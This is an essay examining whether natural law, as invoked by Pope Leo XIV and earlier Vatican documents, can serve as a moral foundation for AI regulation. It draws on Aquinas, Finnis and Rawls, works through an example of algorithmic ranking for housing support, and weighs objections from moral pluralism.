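# Should natural law be the moral foundation for regulating AI?

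## What Pope Leo XIV and the Vatican have said about natural law and AI

Natural law is a body of moral norms that, according to its defenders, follow from human nature and can be known by anyone through reason, without religious revelation or legislation. Unlike the laws of physics, which describe what happens, natural law concerns what people ought to do, and people can break it. Writers usually contrast it with positive law, which people make through statutes, treaties and court rulings. Someone who believes in natural law holds that a parliament does not make murder wrong by forbidding it and could not make it right by allowing it, so enacted law can always be judged by a standard outside itself. Greek and Roman philosophers held versions of this idea before Christianity, and the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gave it the form that most Catholic thinkers still use. Popes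 have often appealed to it when addressing people who do not share their faith.

Natural law entered the discussion of AI regulation in June 2025, when Pope Leo XIV recommended it to delegations from 68 countries in his *Audience with Members of Parliament* (2025) and went on to name AI as a major challenge before them. The Vatican had already published a long note on AI under his predecessor, Francis, and Leo devoted an encyclical, a formal teaching letter, to AI in May 2026. The three texts share a view of the human person and much of their advice to governments. They differ a good deal in their use of natural law, and the term appears least often where the advice on AI is most detailed.

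### Human and artificial intelligence

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a note by two dicasteries, as the departments of the Vatican's central administration are called, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education. Pope Francis approved it on 14 January, and it is dated 28 January, the feast of Aquinas. The dicasteries wrote it mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but hoped it would reach a wider audience.

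The dicasteries first argue that "intelligence" means different things when applied to people and to machines, contrary to a common assumption. AI researchers call a system intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it arrives at them. The dicasteries give the example of the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. Human intelligence, they say, belongs to the whole person and includes both what Aquinas called intellect, the direct grasp of a truth, and reason, which works by inference. It grows through the body, relationships and experiences such as illness or reconciliation, and it aims at truth and goodness more than at completing tasks. On this account, AI imitates some of the products of intelligence but does not think.

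The Vatican holds that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, and that part of its claim could weaken as AI systems improve. In a footnote, however, the dicasteries maintain that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would remain functional in nature, a general point that no test result could count against. The argument offers little to readers who think the human mind is itself a matter of functions, because it rests on an account of the person that they already reject.

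The distinction matters for law because the dicasteries expect that if people equate intelligence with performance, they will come to value one another by performance too. The dicasteries appeal instead to human dignity, which the Vatican defines as the worth every human being has by existing, whatever his or her abilities or conduct. An unconscious patient has it as fully as an engineer does. The dicasteries base this worth on the belief that God created human beings in his own image, and they present human rights, which rest on it, as common ground for people of different convictions. Many secular lawyers already accept this conclusion without relying on its theological premise.

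The dicasteries come closer to a legal rule when they discuss responsibility. A moral agent, as the Vatican uses the term, chooses freely, accepts the consequences and can listen to conscience. Of a machine and a human being, "only the latter is truly a moral agent", so nobody can hand moral responsibility to an AI system, and some person or group must be responsible for a harmful decision. Deep neural networks make those people hard to identify, because the path from input to result is difficult to understand. The dicasteries therefore want human decision-makers to bear ultimate responsibility for what they decide with AI, someone to be accountable at each stage, and regulation to hold every legal entity answerable for its use of the technology. Users also remain responsible for the power they delegate.

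The Vatican says that decisions about a patient's treatment must stay with a human being, and that surveillance is unjustifiable when it exploits people or restricts their freedom for the benefit of a few. On autonomous weapons, it repeats Francis's demand at the 2024 G7 summit that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

All of this resembles natural-law reasoning, because it moves from an account of what human beings are to a claim about what the law should require. The body of the note never uses the term "natural law", but the idea appears in the footnotes. One quotes *Fratelli Tutti* (2020), the encyclical in which Francis writes that reason looks into human nature and "discovers universal values derived from that same nature". Another quotes the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, on an eternal divine law in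 which God enables human beings to share. The note also cites Benedict XVI's address to a congress on natural moral law to support a warning about companies that could manipulate consciences and the democratic process. The Vatican evidently had the tradition in mind, but in the main text it preferred to speak of dignity and of the common good, meaning the social conditions that let people and groups reach their fulfilment.

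### The address to parliamentarians

Leo XIV referred to natural law on 21 June 2025, when he received members of parliament at the Vatican during a conference of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments. He spoke first about the common good and the gap between rich and poor, then about religious freedom and dialogue between religions, and finally about AI. He brought up natural law in the part on religious freedom.

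Leo XIV raised natural law there because he wanted legislators of differing beliefs to have a shared point of reference, one that would not rule out in advance the transcendent, meaning God or whatever lies beyond the material world. He described natural law as "written not by human hands" and as "acknowledged as valid in all times and places". He then quoted Cicero, the Roman statesman of the first century BC, who defined it as "right reason, in accordance with nature, universal, constant and eternal". Cicero held that neither the Senate nor the people can release anyone from this law, and that it is the same in Rome as in Athens. Cicero suits Leo XIV's purpose because he died before the birth of Christ and so did not get the idea from the Church.

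Natural law could bind all human beings even if half of them had never heard of it or denied it, much as a proof can be sound though many people reject it. But Leo wanted it to unite legislators as a point of reference, which it will not do if only some of them recognise it. Cicero offers less support here than he appears to, because he was asserting the law's authority rather than reporting what Romans and Athenians believed. He also held that the law needs no commentator or interpreter, which is difficult to believe if it is supposed to guide parliaments on a technology he could not have imagined.

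Leo XIV then told the parliamentarians that natural law is "the compass by which to take our bearings in legislating and acting", particularly on ethical issues that regard "personal life and privacy". He did not list the issues. The word "privacy" suggests data collection, but the phrase could apply at least as well to medicine or family life. Before turning to AI, he praised the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, as a text that can help to place the inviolable human person at the foundation of the search for truth.

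Leo's remarks on AI were brief and general. He said it will greatly help society, as long as its use does not undermine the identity and dignity of the human person or fundamental freedoms. He described it as a tool that should neither diminish nor replace human beings. He contrasted the "static memory" of a machine with human memory, which joins past, present and future in a search for meaning, and he told the politicians that they could not ignore a challenge of this size. He proposed no statute, regulator or prohibition, and he did not mention natural law again.

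It is therefore natural to read the speech as applying natural law to AI, though Leo XIV did not say this explicitly. Much in the speech supports the reading. He recommended natural law as a compass for legislating in general, and AI is something his audience legislates about. He singled out privacy, which AI puts at risk. He also moved from human rights to AI with the words "This brings us to", as if the inviolability of the person connected them. His closing example was Thomas More, the English chancellor who went to his death in 1535 rather than swear to a religious settlement that Parliament had enacted, which also fits this reading. But the speech does not get from Cicero's eternal law to a test that a particular AI system could pass or fail, so anyone who cites it as a natural-law theory of AI regulation is adding the theory themselves.

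### Natural law and rights in the encyclical

Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, *Rerum Novarum*, and released it ten days later. *Rerum Novarum* is usually treated as the starting point of the Church's Social Doctrine, its body of teaching on society, politics and the economy. The first two chapters of *Magnifica Humanitas* cover the history and principles of that teaching. The next three cover technology and AI; truth, work and freedom; and war and peace.

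The words "natural law" occur once in the running text of those five chapters, in paragraph 32, which discusses Pius XII, pope during the Second World War. Leo XIV recalls that Pius appealed to natural law, meaning objective principles that come before any private or national interest and ought to govern states both internally and in their dealings with one another. Leo then lists the guidelines from Pius that he thinks matter most today: law should take precedence over interests, economic disparity breeds violence, and a society needs associations that mediate between the individual and the state. Natural law itself is not on the list, although the precedence of law over interests is closely related. In the next paragraph, Leo credits John XXIII, who became pope in 1958, with a greater emphasis on the language of rights. Leo's own vocabulary is much closer to John's than to Pius's.

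The letter relies on the idea of natural law more than it uses the term. In paragraph 56, Leo XIV describes two dangers to human rights. Governments and others may affirm rights on paper while violating human dignity in practice, and people may lose sight of why rights are universal. He considers the second danger the root of the problem. His remedy, which he takes from Francis, is to use reason to examine human nature seriously. Reason can then discover values that apply to everyone because they derive from that nature. This is a natural law argument, although Leo doesn't call it one there. He warns that if people gave up this inquiry, those in power might one day deny rights that now seem untouchable, perhaps after obtaining the apparent consent of frightened or manipulated populations.

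That warning bears on AI more directly than anything in the June speech, though the connection is clear only when two distant passages are read together. In paragraph 133, Leo XIV observes that people with great technological and economic resources can influence what large numbers of others believe about humanity, the family and even God. He connects this power with the loss of what John Paul II called "a universal truth about the good, knowable by human reason". If a society bases rights only on agreement, the laws that ought to restrain the owners of digital platforms and AI systems will depend on opinions those owners can help shape. The laws therefore need a basis that does not change with opinion, and Leo proposes human nature, as reason understands it.

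This seems the best argument for natural law that anyone could draw from the encyclical, and none of its steps requires a religious premise. But it shows only that a foundation independent of consensus would be useful, not that one exists or that legislators could identify it without relying on the same public debate that Leo fears others will corrupt. An obvious alternative is a constitution with entrenched rights and independent courts, which people can set up without agreeing about human nature. Leo would presumably answer that such rights last only as long as people remember what justifies them, and that a right without a known foundation is already becoming a formality. He offers no historical evidence in the paragraph for this prediction about how societies behave.

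### What Leo asks of AI law

In the encyclical, Leo XIV calls his criteria for judging AI the principles of Social Doctrine rather than natural law. In paragraph 96 he makes these principles the standard for assessing power in the digital world, and he then applies them to AI.

| Principle | Meaning | What Leo XIV draws from it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Every person has worth by existing | Systems must not treat some lives as less worthy or exclude people without appeal |
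| Common good | The social conditions that let people and groups reach their fulfilment | Critics should name the new monopolies over data, computing and regulatory influence |
| Universal destination of goods | The goods of the earth are for everyone, and private property is subordinate to that purpose | Everyone should have access to the technology and to the education it takes to use it |
| Subsidiarity | Higher authorities should not take over what smaller communities can do | Communities should be able to make choices and corrections, not merely monitor standards that others set |
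| Solidarity | The future of each person depends on that of all | The public should recognise the hidden and often exploited workers who sustain AI systems |
| Social justice | Institutions should let everyone, the weakest above all, live with dignity | Justice should shape the design of a system as well as its later use |

Catholics have usually invoked subsidiarity to keep the state from absorbing families, unions and local bodies. Leo XIV argues that in the digital world, large technology companies have replaced the state as the highest level and set the conditions of everyday life for everyone beneath them. Subsidiarity thus becomes a reason for governments to act, by securing transparency, independent checks, fair access to data and a means of recourse.

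These principles do not have quite the same standing as natural law. Natural law is supposed to be available to anyone who reasons well, whereas Leo XIV writes that Social Doctrine arises from faith and its vision of reality. He describes it as a process of shared discernment rather than a handbook of norms to apply. The process draws on philosophy and the social sciences and leaves technical solutions to politics. A legislator who does not share the faith can still accept dignity or subsidiarity on other grounds, and paragraph 56 points to one such ground. But Leo does not show that reason alone would arrive at each principle. A secular reader would want that argument for some of them, such as the claim that property is always subordinate to a universal purpose.

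Leo XIV wants legislators to define responsibility at every stage, from the designers of a system to the people who rely on it, so that someone must always justify a decision and remedy the harm it causes. Because he thinks an abstract appeal to ethics is not enough, he asks in paragraph 106 for strong laws, independent oversight, users who understand what they are using, and politicians who do not leave the matter to others. He accepts that this may at times mean adopting AI more slowly. He also wants people to be able to understand and contest decisions where algorithms influence credit, hiring or access to services.

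In paragraph 107, Leo XIV discusses alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Later in the letter he encourages developers to instil sound judgement in their systems as far as they can, but here he argues that making AI more moral is not enough if a few people determine the morality, because their outlook then becomes an invisible part of the infrastructure everyone else depends on. He wants the ethical frameworks to be openly discussed and held to shared standards of social justice.

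This is compatible with a belief in objective moral truth, though it is slightly surprising from someone who defends that belief. If some values are simply correct, it might seem to matter much more whether an AI system has them than who put them there. But reason may be able to discover moral truths while any small group of reasoners, especially one with money at stake, is still liable to get them wrong, so open argument is the sensible way to look for them. The same caution would apply to a church, and Leo XIV grants as much early in the letter, where he repeats that the Church claims no monopoly on truth.

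Leo XIV's firmest rule concerns weapons. He holds that it is impermissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems, because moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person, and calculation supplies none of these. From this he derives requirements that a treaty could contain: investigators must be able to reconstruct how a military system reached a decision, the use of lethal force must remain under effective and responsible human control, and states must agree on a common framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians. One may doubt the premise about calculation, but of everything in these texts on AI, this argument looks most like natural law, because he derives a legal prohibition from a claim about human moral capacities without appealing to scripture.

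Few of the encyclical's other proposals take that form. To protect children online, for instance, Leo XIV endorses legislation that sets age limits, though he does not name an age, and makes service providers accountable so that the burden does not fall on families alone.

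## How natural law is supposed to lead to a rule about AI

A natural lawyer needs a method for getting from a claim about human nature to a rule a court could apply, and Leo XIV leaves most of that method to the tradition he draws on. Thomas Aquinas set it out in the *Treatise on Law*, the usual name for questions 90 to 97 of the second part of his *Summa Theologiae* (written between about 1265 and 1274). He defines a law as a rule of reason for the common good, made and announced by whoever has charge of a community. A sovereign's will must accord with reason, he writes, or it would "savor of lawlessness". On his account, natural law is the share human beings have in God's plan for ordering creation, because they can partly understand that plan and freely act on it. He nevertheless thinks that everyone knows its most general principles. Some recent philosophers, such as Philippa Foot, have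 defended a similar account of the human good without a divine lawgiver.

### From the first precept to a statute

In question 94, *The Natural Law*, Aquinas compares reasoning about what to do with reasoning about what is true. All reasoning about what is true relies on the principle that one cannot affirm and deny the same thing at once, and nobody can prove this principle from anything more basic. Reasoning about what to do relies in the same way on the precept that people should do and pursue good and avoid evil. By itself the precept gives almost no guidance, since a burglar also pursues something he thinks is good.

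Aquinas finds the content of natural law in human inclinations. Like everything else that exists, human beings tend to preserve themselves, so whatever protects life belongs to natural law. Like other animals, they mate and raise their young. As rational beings, they want to know the truth about God and to live in society, so they should avoid ignorance and avoid offending the people they live with. Reason recognises the objects of these inclinations as goods, and it must also govern the inclinations. Aquinas needs that qualification because people are also strongly inclined to seek power and prestige, which natural lawyers generally do not list as goods.

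Germain Grisez, an American philosopher, argued in *The First Principle of Practical Reason* (1965) that Aquinas recognised many self-evident principles. He was rejecting the view of many readers that, for Aquinas, people find the command "do good" in their conscience and deduce every other moral rule from it. If Grisez is right, nobody should expect to deduce a rule about AI from "do good" alone.

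In question 95, *Human Law*, Aquinas says that human law comes from natural law in two ways. A legislator may draw a conclusion from a principle, as a scientist does. For example, if one should do no evil to anyone, one should not kill. Or the legislator may make a determination, which is a choice among several reasonable ways to put a principle into effect. Natural law requires the punishment of wrongdoers, for instance, but does not fix the sentence. Aquinas compares this legislator to a craftsman who starts with the general idea of a house and has to decide on the shape of a particular one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories*, the legal philosopher John Finnis gives the modern example of a town that commissions a maternity hospital. The commission rules out doors two feet high, but the architect could have designed almost every detail differently.

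A ban on murder gets some of its force from natural law, while a ten-year prison sentence gets its force from human law alone. Finnis argues that the sentence still has moral weight. A community ought to protect people from assault and needs an authority to decide how, so the authority's decisions normally give citizens a moral reason to comply. The distinction also explains how just laws can differ between countries.

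Aquinas expected rules to become less reliable as they become more specific. For example, we should return property we are keeping for someone else, but not if the owner means to use it against our country, and each condition a legislator adds to the rule gives it another way to fail. The same is presumably true of a principle of openness about AI. It is plausible that people should be able to learn how a system judged them, but much less plausible that a bank must publish the exact signals its software uses to detect fraud.

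Aquinas also did not want the law to enforce all of morality. In question 96, *The power of human law*, he argues that because most people are not perfect in virtue, the law should forbid only the graver vices, which most people can avoid, and chiefly those that hurt others, such as murder and theft. If the law demands more, he says, people who cannot bear the burden will come to despise it and do worse things. This limits what a natural law theorist can ask of AI law. Leo XIV warns in paragraph 100 of his encyclical that ready-made answers can weaken people's creativity and judgment, and that simulated affection can erode the desire for real relationships. A legislator could agree and still let adults use a chatbot lazily, while forbidding a company to use one to defraud them.

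### Hume's objection and Finnis's basic goods

Critics have most often attacked the step from inclinations to precepts. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, complained that writers on morals slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Hume's Law, as philosophers now call it, is the principle that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. For example, the fact that human beings seek knowledge does not entail that they ought to seek it. Likewise, even if people have a conscience and machines lack one, that alone does not entail that a machine ought not to decide who gets a loan.

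Defenders of the traditional view answer that a description of a living thing's nature already includes its purposes, and therefore what it means for that thing to do well. An oak with rotten roots is a defective oak, whatever anyone feels about it. *Aquinas on Natural Law, Natural Inclinations, and Absolute Moral Norms* (2025), an article in the journal *New Blackfriars*, places this idea within a view of the whole cosmos as intelligible and teleological, meaning that things in it tend towards ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002), Hume's Law shows at most that natural law theorists need "bridge truths" to connect claims about human nature with claims about human goods.

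That seems right, and it makes the dispute one about metaphysics rather than logic, though still a serious one. A legislator who thinks that evolution produced human inclinations without any purpose will not accept the bridging premise. The natural law theorist also has to explain how anyone can tell which uses of a human capacity fulfil it.

Finnis replies that he makes no such inference. On his theory, people who think about what to do grasp directly that certain ends are worth pursuing for their own sake. In 1980 he listed seven of these basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. People must know that they can find things out before they can see that knowledge is worth having, but Finnis thinks this fact prompts the insight and is not a premise for it. So "natural" in "natural law" means "of reason". He accepts that the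 goods depend on human nature, but he thinks people learn what human nature is partly by understanding what is good for them.

The basic goods are not themselves moral rules, since a robber may kill for money he needs to pursue one of them. Finnis thinks moral principles such as the Golden Rule come from considering all the goods together, in other people's lives as well as one's own. He also holds that instances of the goods are incommensurable, meaning that their worth cannot be compared on a common scale. He therefore argues that deliberately destroying one instance of a basic good to obtain another is always wrong, because the choice would make sense only if the second were worth more.

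Finnis escapes Hume's objection, but he has less to offer anyone who does not share the insight. He can say that people who argue against all reasons for action refute themselves. That is a good answer to a complete sceptic, but it doesn't help decide what belongs on the list of basic goods. Natural lawyers disagree, for example, about pleasure, which Finnis left out, and marriage, which he later added. Oderberg (2020), in *The Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Law*, objects from the traditional side that Finnis and his allies make remarkably little explicit use of metaphysics, and calls their approach "agent-centered" rather than "world-centered". For AI law, the choice between the two schools matters most when an argument depends on what machines are. Finnis's goods are enough to begin an argument about what a city owes people who apply for help, but the claim that no machine could ever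 judge a person requires the kind of metaphysics Oderberg wants.

### A worked example: ranking families for housing support

In paragraphs 103 to 105 of the encyclical, Leo XIV considers an algorithm that in practice selects who is worthy, with nobody responsible for the judgment. He adds that the exclusions are hard to object to because they appear neutral. Suppose a city uses such a system to rank families who apply for housing support. Officials accept every ranking without review and pay every family above a cut-off, and families below it cannot appeal. The following derivation only illustrates how Aquinas's method might apply to this city, and neither Aquinas nor Leo XIV sets it out.

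1. People should pursue good and avoid evil.
2. Life is a good, and so is living with others on fair terms.
3. One should therefore do no evil to anyone, and it is an evil to refuse a family the shelter it is due.
4. Any method of ranking large numbers of people will sometimes refuse a family wrongly.
5. An authority that can foresee wrongful refusals, and can correct them at a reasonable cost, does evil to those families if it makes no attempt to correct them.
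6. It cannot correct them reliably unless families can challenge a ranking and some identifiable person or body has the duty to answer and the power to change the result.

So someone must answer for the judgment, and it must be open to challenge. Both requirements are conclusions in Aquinas's sense, although they depend on factual claims in steps 4 and 6 as well as on moral principles. His own example also needs a further premise, since "do no evil to anyone" forbids killing only if killing someone does that person evil.

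Step 4 is easy to defend. Grumulaitis (2025), in *Legal Regulation of AI and Morality*, describes a recruitment system that Amazon trained on ten years of its own hiring and tested in 2014. Men had been more successful in those years, so the system ranked women lower, partly because of hobbies typical of women. Programmers tried to modify it, but Amazon eventually abandoned it. Today's systems are far more capable, but the argument requires only that they sometimes make mistakes.

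Grumulaitis, a doctoral student in law at Vilnius, also sees a gap in the EU's data protection law. By his reading, it holds companies responsible for the accuracy of the data they collect but not of the predictions they derive from it. The city's ranking is such a prediction, so a right to correct one's date of birth or income would not satisfy step 6. The system could rank the family wrongly even if every input were right.

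Someone who rejects the conclusion should probably dispute step 5. Perhaps the system makes fewer mistakes than the officials did, and an appeals office would cost as much as housing fifty families. Aquinas also provides an argument for this side. He prefers fixed laws to judges' discretion, partly because legislators have time to consider many cases, while a judge deciding about a particular person may be swayed by love or hatred. A ranking system likewise has no personal ties to the people it ranks.

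But Aquinas also saw that a general rule can go wrong in a case its makers did not foresee. If the law of a besieged city keeps the gates shut, and the enemy is chasing the city's own defenders towards them, someone ought to open the gates. Except in an emergency, he leaves such decisions to people in authority, and an appeals office would have roughly that kind of authority. He also counts a law as unjust if it imposes burdens unequally, even when it aims at the common good. A city that saves money by tolerating wrongful refusals puts the burden on the families it has wronged. It must spend something on finding them, though how much is a matter of degree.

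Even so, the city council or the legislature still has most of the drafting to do.

| Matter | What follows as a conclusion | What the legislator must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Some person or body must answer for each refusal | Whether that is the agency, the developer or both, and what penalties they face |
| Appeal | Families must have a real chance to contest a ranking | Whether they have thirty days or ninety, and who hears the case |
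| Errors | The city must look for wrongful refusals and put them right | What error rate requires the city to suspend the system |
| Audits | Someone must check how the system performs | Whether checks take place every six months or every year, and who pays |
| Reasons | Families must learn enough to raise an objection | How detailed the explanation must be and what form it takes |

Nothing in the last column follows from natural law. If the legislature chooses thirty days for an appeal, that number binds people only because the legislature chose it. But the legislature could not choose one hour, or accept so many errors that the ranking was little better than a lottery, for the same reason that the hospital cannot have two-foot doors.

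### Whether a human being has to answer

The derivation requires someone to answer for a ranking, but it does not show that this must be a human. A second AI system might hear appeals and correct mistakes faster than any official. To rule this out, a natural law theorist needs a premise about machines. *Dignidad humana y agencia en la era algorítmica* ("Human dignity and agency in the algorithmic age") (Ramos-Zaga, 2026) offers one.

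Ramos-Zaga, a lawyer who teaches in Lima, thinks that proposals for regulating AI are fragmented because they lack an account of the human being. He bases his account on Aristotle and Aquinas, for whom the soul is the form of the body, the principle that makes a person a single living thing. He argues that artificial systems lack this unity, as well as consciousness and genuine intentionality, the capacity of a thought to be about something. He cites John Searle's Chinese room as evidence that computation does not produce understanding. In this thought experiment, someone follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding any of them.

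Ramos-Zaga holds that the difference is one of kind, not degree, so no technical progress could remove it. He concludes that the law should reserve moral judgment for humans and limit what they may delegate to algorithms. He also wants the law to follow a principle of "technological subsidiarity". By analogy with the Church's principle of subsidiarity, this would presumably keep machines from taking over what people can do for themselves.

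This is the traditional way of arguing, but Hume's objection applies to one step. Even if no machine is conscious, it does not follow that a machine must not decide an appeal. Doctors rightly trust thermometers, which are not conscious either. Ramos-Zaga also needs the premise that people have a claim to a judge who can understand what a judgment means for them when it will seriously affect their lives. Many people with no opinion about souls or forms would accept that premise, and it seems to support his conclusion more than the metaphysics does.

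A more modest argument is that a legislature can dismiss an official or fine a company but cannot penalize a ranking model in a comparable way. This supports holding humans accountable without settling what a mind is, though it would weaken if someone found a way to hold machines accountable.

Grumulaitis starts with legislation, asking whether the EU's AI Act sufficiently reflects fundamental moral principles. He thinks the growing debate over whether everything AI provides is acceptable implies the natural-law idea that regulation needs a moral foundation. But that debate is not enough to support natural law, because nearly everyone who wants AI law wants it to be morally good, including people who reject natural law. A specifically natural-law argument has to show that some rule follows from human nature or basic goods, as Ramos-Zaga tries to do.

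### How much natural law leaves undecided

Most of an AI statute would consist of determinations. Legislators have to decide whether a developer needs a licence and at what level of capability, how to divide liability between developers and users, and whether companies may publish a powerful model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Aquinas's principles do not settle any of these questions, and a critic may fairly ask what legislators gain from them.

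Natural lawyers do not regard this as a failure, because they think a foundation should set limits and let legislators choose within them. Aquinas wants experienced and prudent people to make determinations, and thinks their judgment deserves respect even where they cannot prove it. The limits do have some effect, since in the housing example they exclude a system that a city short of money might well want.

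The limits may not be tight enough to help in harder cases. In the dispute over publishing model weights, one side can appeal to the lives that could be lost to misuse and the other to the knowledge that open research produces. Life and knowledge are both basic goods. If Finnis is right that they have no common measure, legislators learn only that they must respect both and that a cost-benefit figure can't settle the trade-off.

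People can also disagree about whether a rule is a conclusion or a determination. Leo XIV treats human control over lethal force as something no state may give up. If natural law likewise requires a human decision on every housing appeal, a country that automated its appeals would do wrong however well the system worked. If the requirement is a determination, the country could try automation, compare the results and change its mind. Aquinas's analogies and few examples of the difference do not settle a new case like this one. A natural lawyer could therefore mistake a policy preference for a conclusion and tell legislators they have no right to change it.

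## Whether a society of many faiths and none can accept natural law

Leo XIV's address to the parliamentarians made two claims that need separate defences. The first is that people in all times and places acknowledge natural law. The second is that natural law should be a legislator's compass, which raises a question of fairness because the resulting laws would also bind citizens who reject it. Historical evidence could refute the first claim without refuting the second, because parliaments often act on principles that some citizens do not share.

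Few writers have replied directly to what Leo said about natural law, and those who have mostly agree with him. Cavedon (2025), in *Pope Leo XIV Speaks on Natural Law, Human Rights, and Artificial Intelligence*, connects the passage with Leo's wider concern for unity and treats common dignity as the basis of dialogue. Hungarian Conservative's *Restoring the Natural Law in the Body Politic* also welcomes it. No prominent secular or legal-positivist philosopher seems to have answered it. Most of the objections below therefore come from work on the older tradition or on moral disagreement in general, and several were written before Leo became pope.

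### Whether people everywhere recognise natural law

The Church set out its evidence in *In Search of a Universal Ethic* (2009), a study by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican. The Commission found the golden rule, in some form, in most of the world's wisdom traditions. Confucius taught it, Hindu texts connect it with doing no harm to any creature, and the Buddhist precepts against killing, stealing and lying agree with it. The Commission adds that people everywhere condemn murder and theft, and that most cultures admire courage and compassion for the weak.

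This is fairly good evidence that people share some moral judgments. But natural law is also a theory of where those judgments come from, and the traditions disagree about that. In the ninth century, the Mu'tazilite school of Islam taught that reason can know good and evil. The Ash'arites, who according to the Commission dominate Sunni orthodoxy, hold that only God's revelation defines them. An Ash'arite legislator could condemn theft as firmly as Aquinas did and vote for every AI law Leo wants, while denying that natural law exists. *Natural law and universal ethics*, a 2015 article on the Commission's study, also observes that appeals to natural law have almost disappeared outside limited, mainly Catholic circles.

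The golden rule also leaves open who counts as "others". The Commission quotes a Hindu text that directs men of "the three principal classes" to follow ancient custom. Some Christians kept slaves for centuries, even though the golden rule was in their Gospels.

In paragraph 176 of his encyclical, Leo XIV recalls that Church institutions owned slaves in antiquity and the Middle Ages, and that in the early modern period the papacy, at the request of sovereigns, legitimised forms of subjugation, including in some cases the enslavement of "infidels". The Church formally and universally condemned slavery only in the nineteenth century. He writes that the Church took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery is fully incompatible with human dignity, and he asks for pardon. He presents the change as growth in understanding what God has revealed. But he also believes that reason can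 discover universal values in human nature, and for most of that time capable people reasoned about human nature without concluding that nobody may own another person.

A defender of natural law can reply that a moral truth, like a sound proof, may hold before people accept it. If slavery became wrong only when most people condemned it, the first abolitionists were mistaken, which is hard to believe. Some early critics of oppression also drew on natural law. The Commission cites Francisco de Vitoria and other sixteenth-century Spanish theologians, who used it to defend the rights of the peoples of America against imperial ideology.

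The reply succeeds, but accepting it means giving up Leo's claim that people everywhere acknowledge natural law. It also means that today's readings of natural law may contain errors that seem as obviously right to us as slavery seemed to many earlier Christians. The Commission largely accepts this. It admits that theologians have sometimes used natural law to justify positions that later turned out to reflect their own time, and it lists slavery, lending at interest, duelling and the death penalty as questions on which moral reflection has changed. It advises people to be "modest and prudent" in calling the precepts obvious. Leo himself revises the tradition in paragraph 192 by calling just war theory outdated, though he keeps a strict right of self-defence.

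Legislators therefore have reason to treat detailed conclusions about AI as provisional, especially when the technology changes quickly. They can be more confident in the general rule that no one should be treated as worth less than others, because the failure Leo regrets came from applying that rule to too few people.

The Church also deals with uncertainty about natural law through its teaching authority. The Commission describes this authority as the "guarantor and interpreter" of natural law, on the ground that revelation includes that law's requirements. This may settle disputes among Catholics, but it cannot settle them in a parliament, where most members may have no reason to accept the Church's authority.

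Some Christians also doubt that human reason is reliable enough. In *Pope Leo XIV's "Magnifica Humanitas"*, De Chirico (2026), an evangelical pastor and theologian in Rome, makes a Protestant case against the encyclical, though he does not mention natural law by name. He objects that Leo regards human beings as wounded by sin but still able to know God's will and follow it. If sin has done more damage than that, people could agree about human nature and all be wrong. The dispute is partly about degree, since the Commission also says that sin can obscure the precepts of natural law or even erase them from the heart.

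De Chirico nevertheless has few objections to Leo's advice on AI. In the first part of his review, in *Evangelical Focus* (2026), he writes that Leo's practical guidelines are not radically different from those of UNESCO, the European Union or the OECD. He attributes the agreement to common grace, the help that many Protestants believe God gives to all people, whether or not they have faith. So he can support accountability and transparency in AI while rejecting Leo's account of how people know what is right.

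### Whether it may justify laws for people who reject it

The American political philosopher John Rawls thought that a free society should expect agreement of this sort and not ask for more. He argued that free institutions normally produce many reasonable but incompatible "comprehensive doctrines", his term for religious, philosophical and moral views of life as a whole, such as Catholicism and utilitarianism. Since laws coerce people who hold other doctrines, he wanted citizens to justify the most basic laws by public reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* defines the general idea as a requirement that the rules of common life be in some sense justifiable to everyone over whom they claim authority.

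Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, bases the test on reciprocity. People who propose a law must think it at least reasonable for others to accept its terms as free and equal citizens, and not because someone dominates or manipulates them. The test covers constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, which would probably include a family's access to housing but not the interval between audits of an AI system. It applies to judges, officials, legislators, candidates, and citizens when they vote, but not to churches, universities or newspapers. Leo was therefore free to recommend natural law to parliamentarians, but a parliamentarian who relied on it to defend a law would have to pass the test.

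Leo did not want legislators to exclude the transcendent in advance, and Rawls does not ask them to. Under what Rawls calls "the proviso", they may introduce religious or philosophical doctrines at any time, as long as they also give, in due course, public reasons sufficient to support the same law. This duty is moral, and he thinks a legal one would violate freedom of speech. He also allows Catholic ideas of solidarity and the common good if their supporters express them as political values, and he praises Finnis's account of the common good as especially clear.

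But he puts accounts of human nature aside, including the Thomist belief that everyone desires the vision of God above all else. Natural law can then be one of several reasons for supporting the same political principles. Rawls calls this an overlapping consensus. His example is the Muslim legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, who defends constitutional government from the Qur'an and expects non-Muslims to have their own reasons. Catholics could take part on the same terms, but natural law would no longer be the shared foundation that Leo made it.

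Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, extends this approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory contains the whole truth. Even if one did, its supporters could not rely on evidence and reason to persuade everyone else, so designing powerful systems around it would impose some people's values on others and might lead to domination. To find fair principles, one could start from human rights, which people already support for different reasons, or ask what principles people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society.

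Gabriel is discussing the values inside AI systems, but his argument seems to apply at least as well to law, which people cannot opt out of. Leo has a similar worry about technology companies. In August 2026, the National Catholic Reporter reported his warning to Catholic lawmakers that innovation could become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism". He would presumably distinguish a company's private outlook from a natural law that anyone can discover by reason, but people who do not recognize such a law may find the distinction hard to see.

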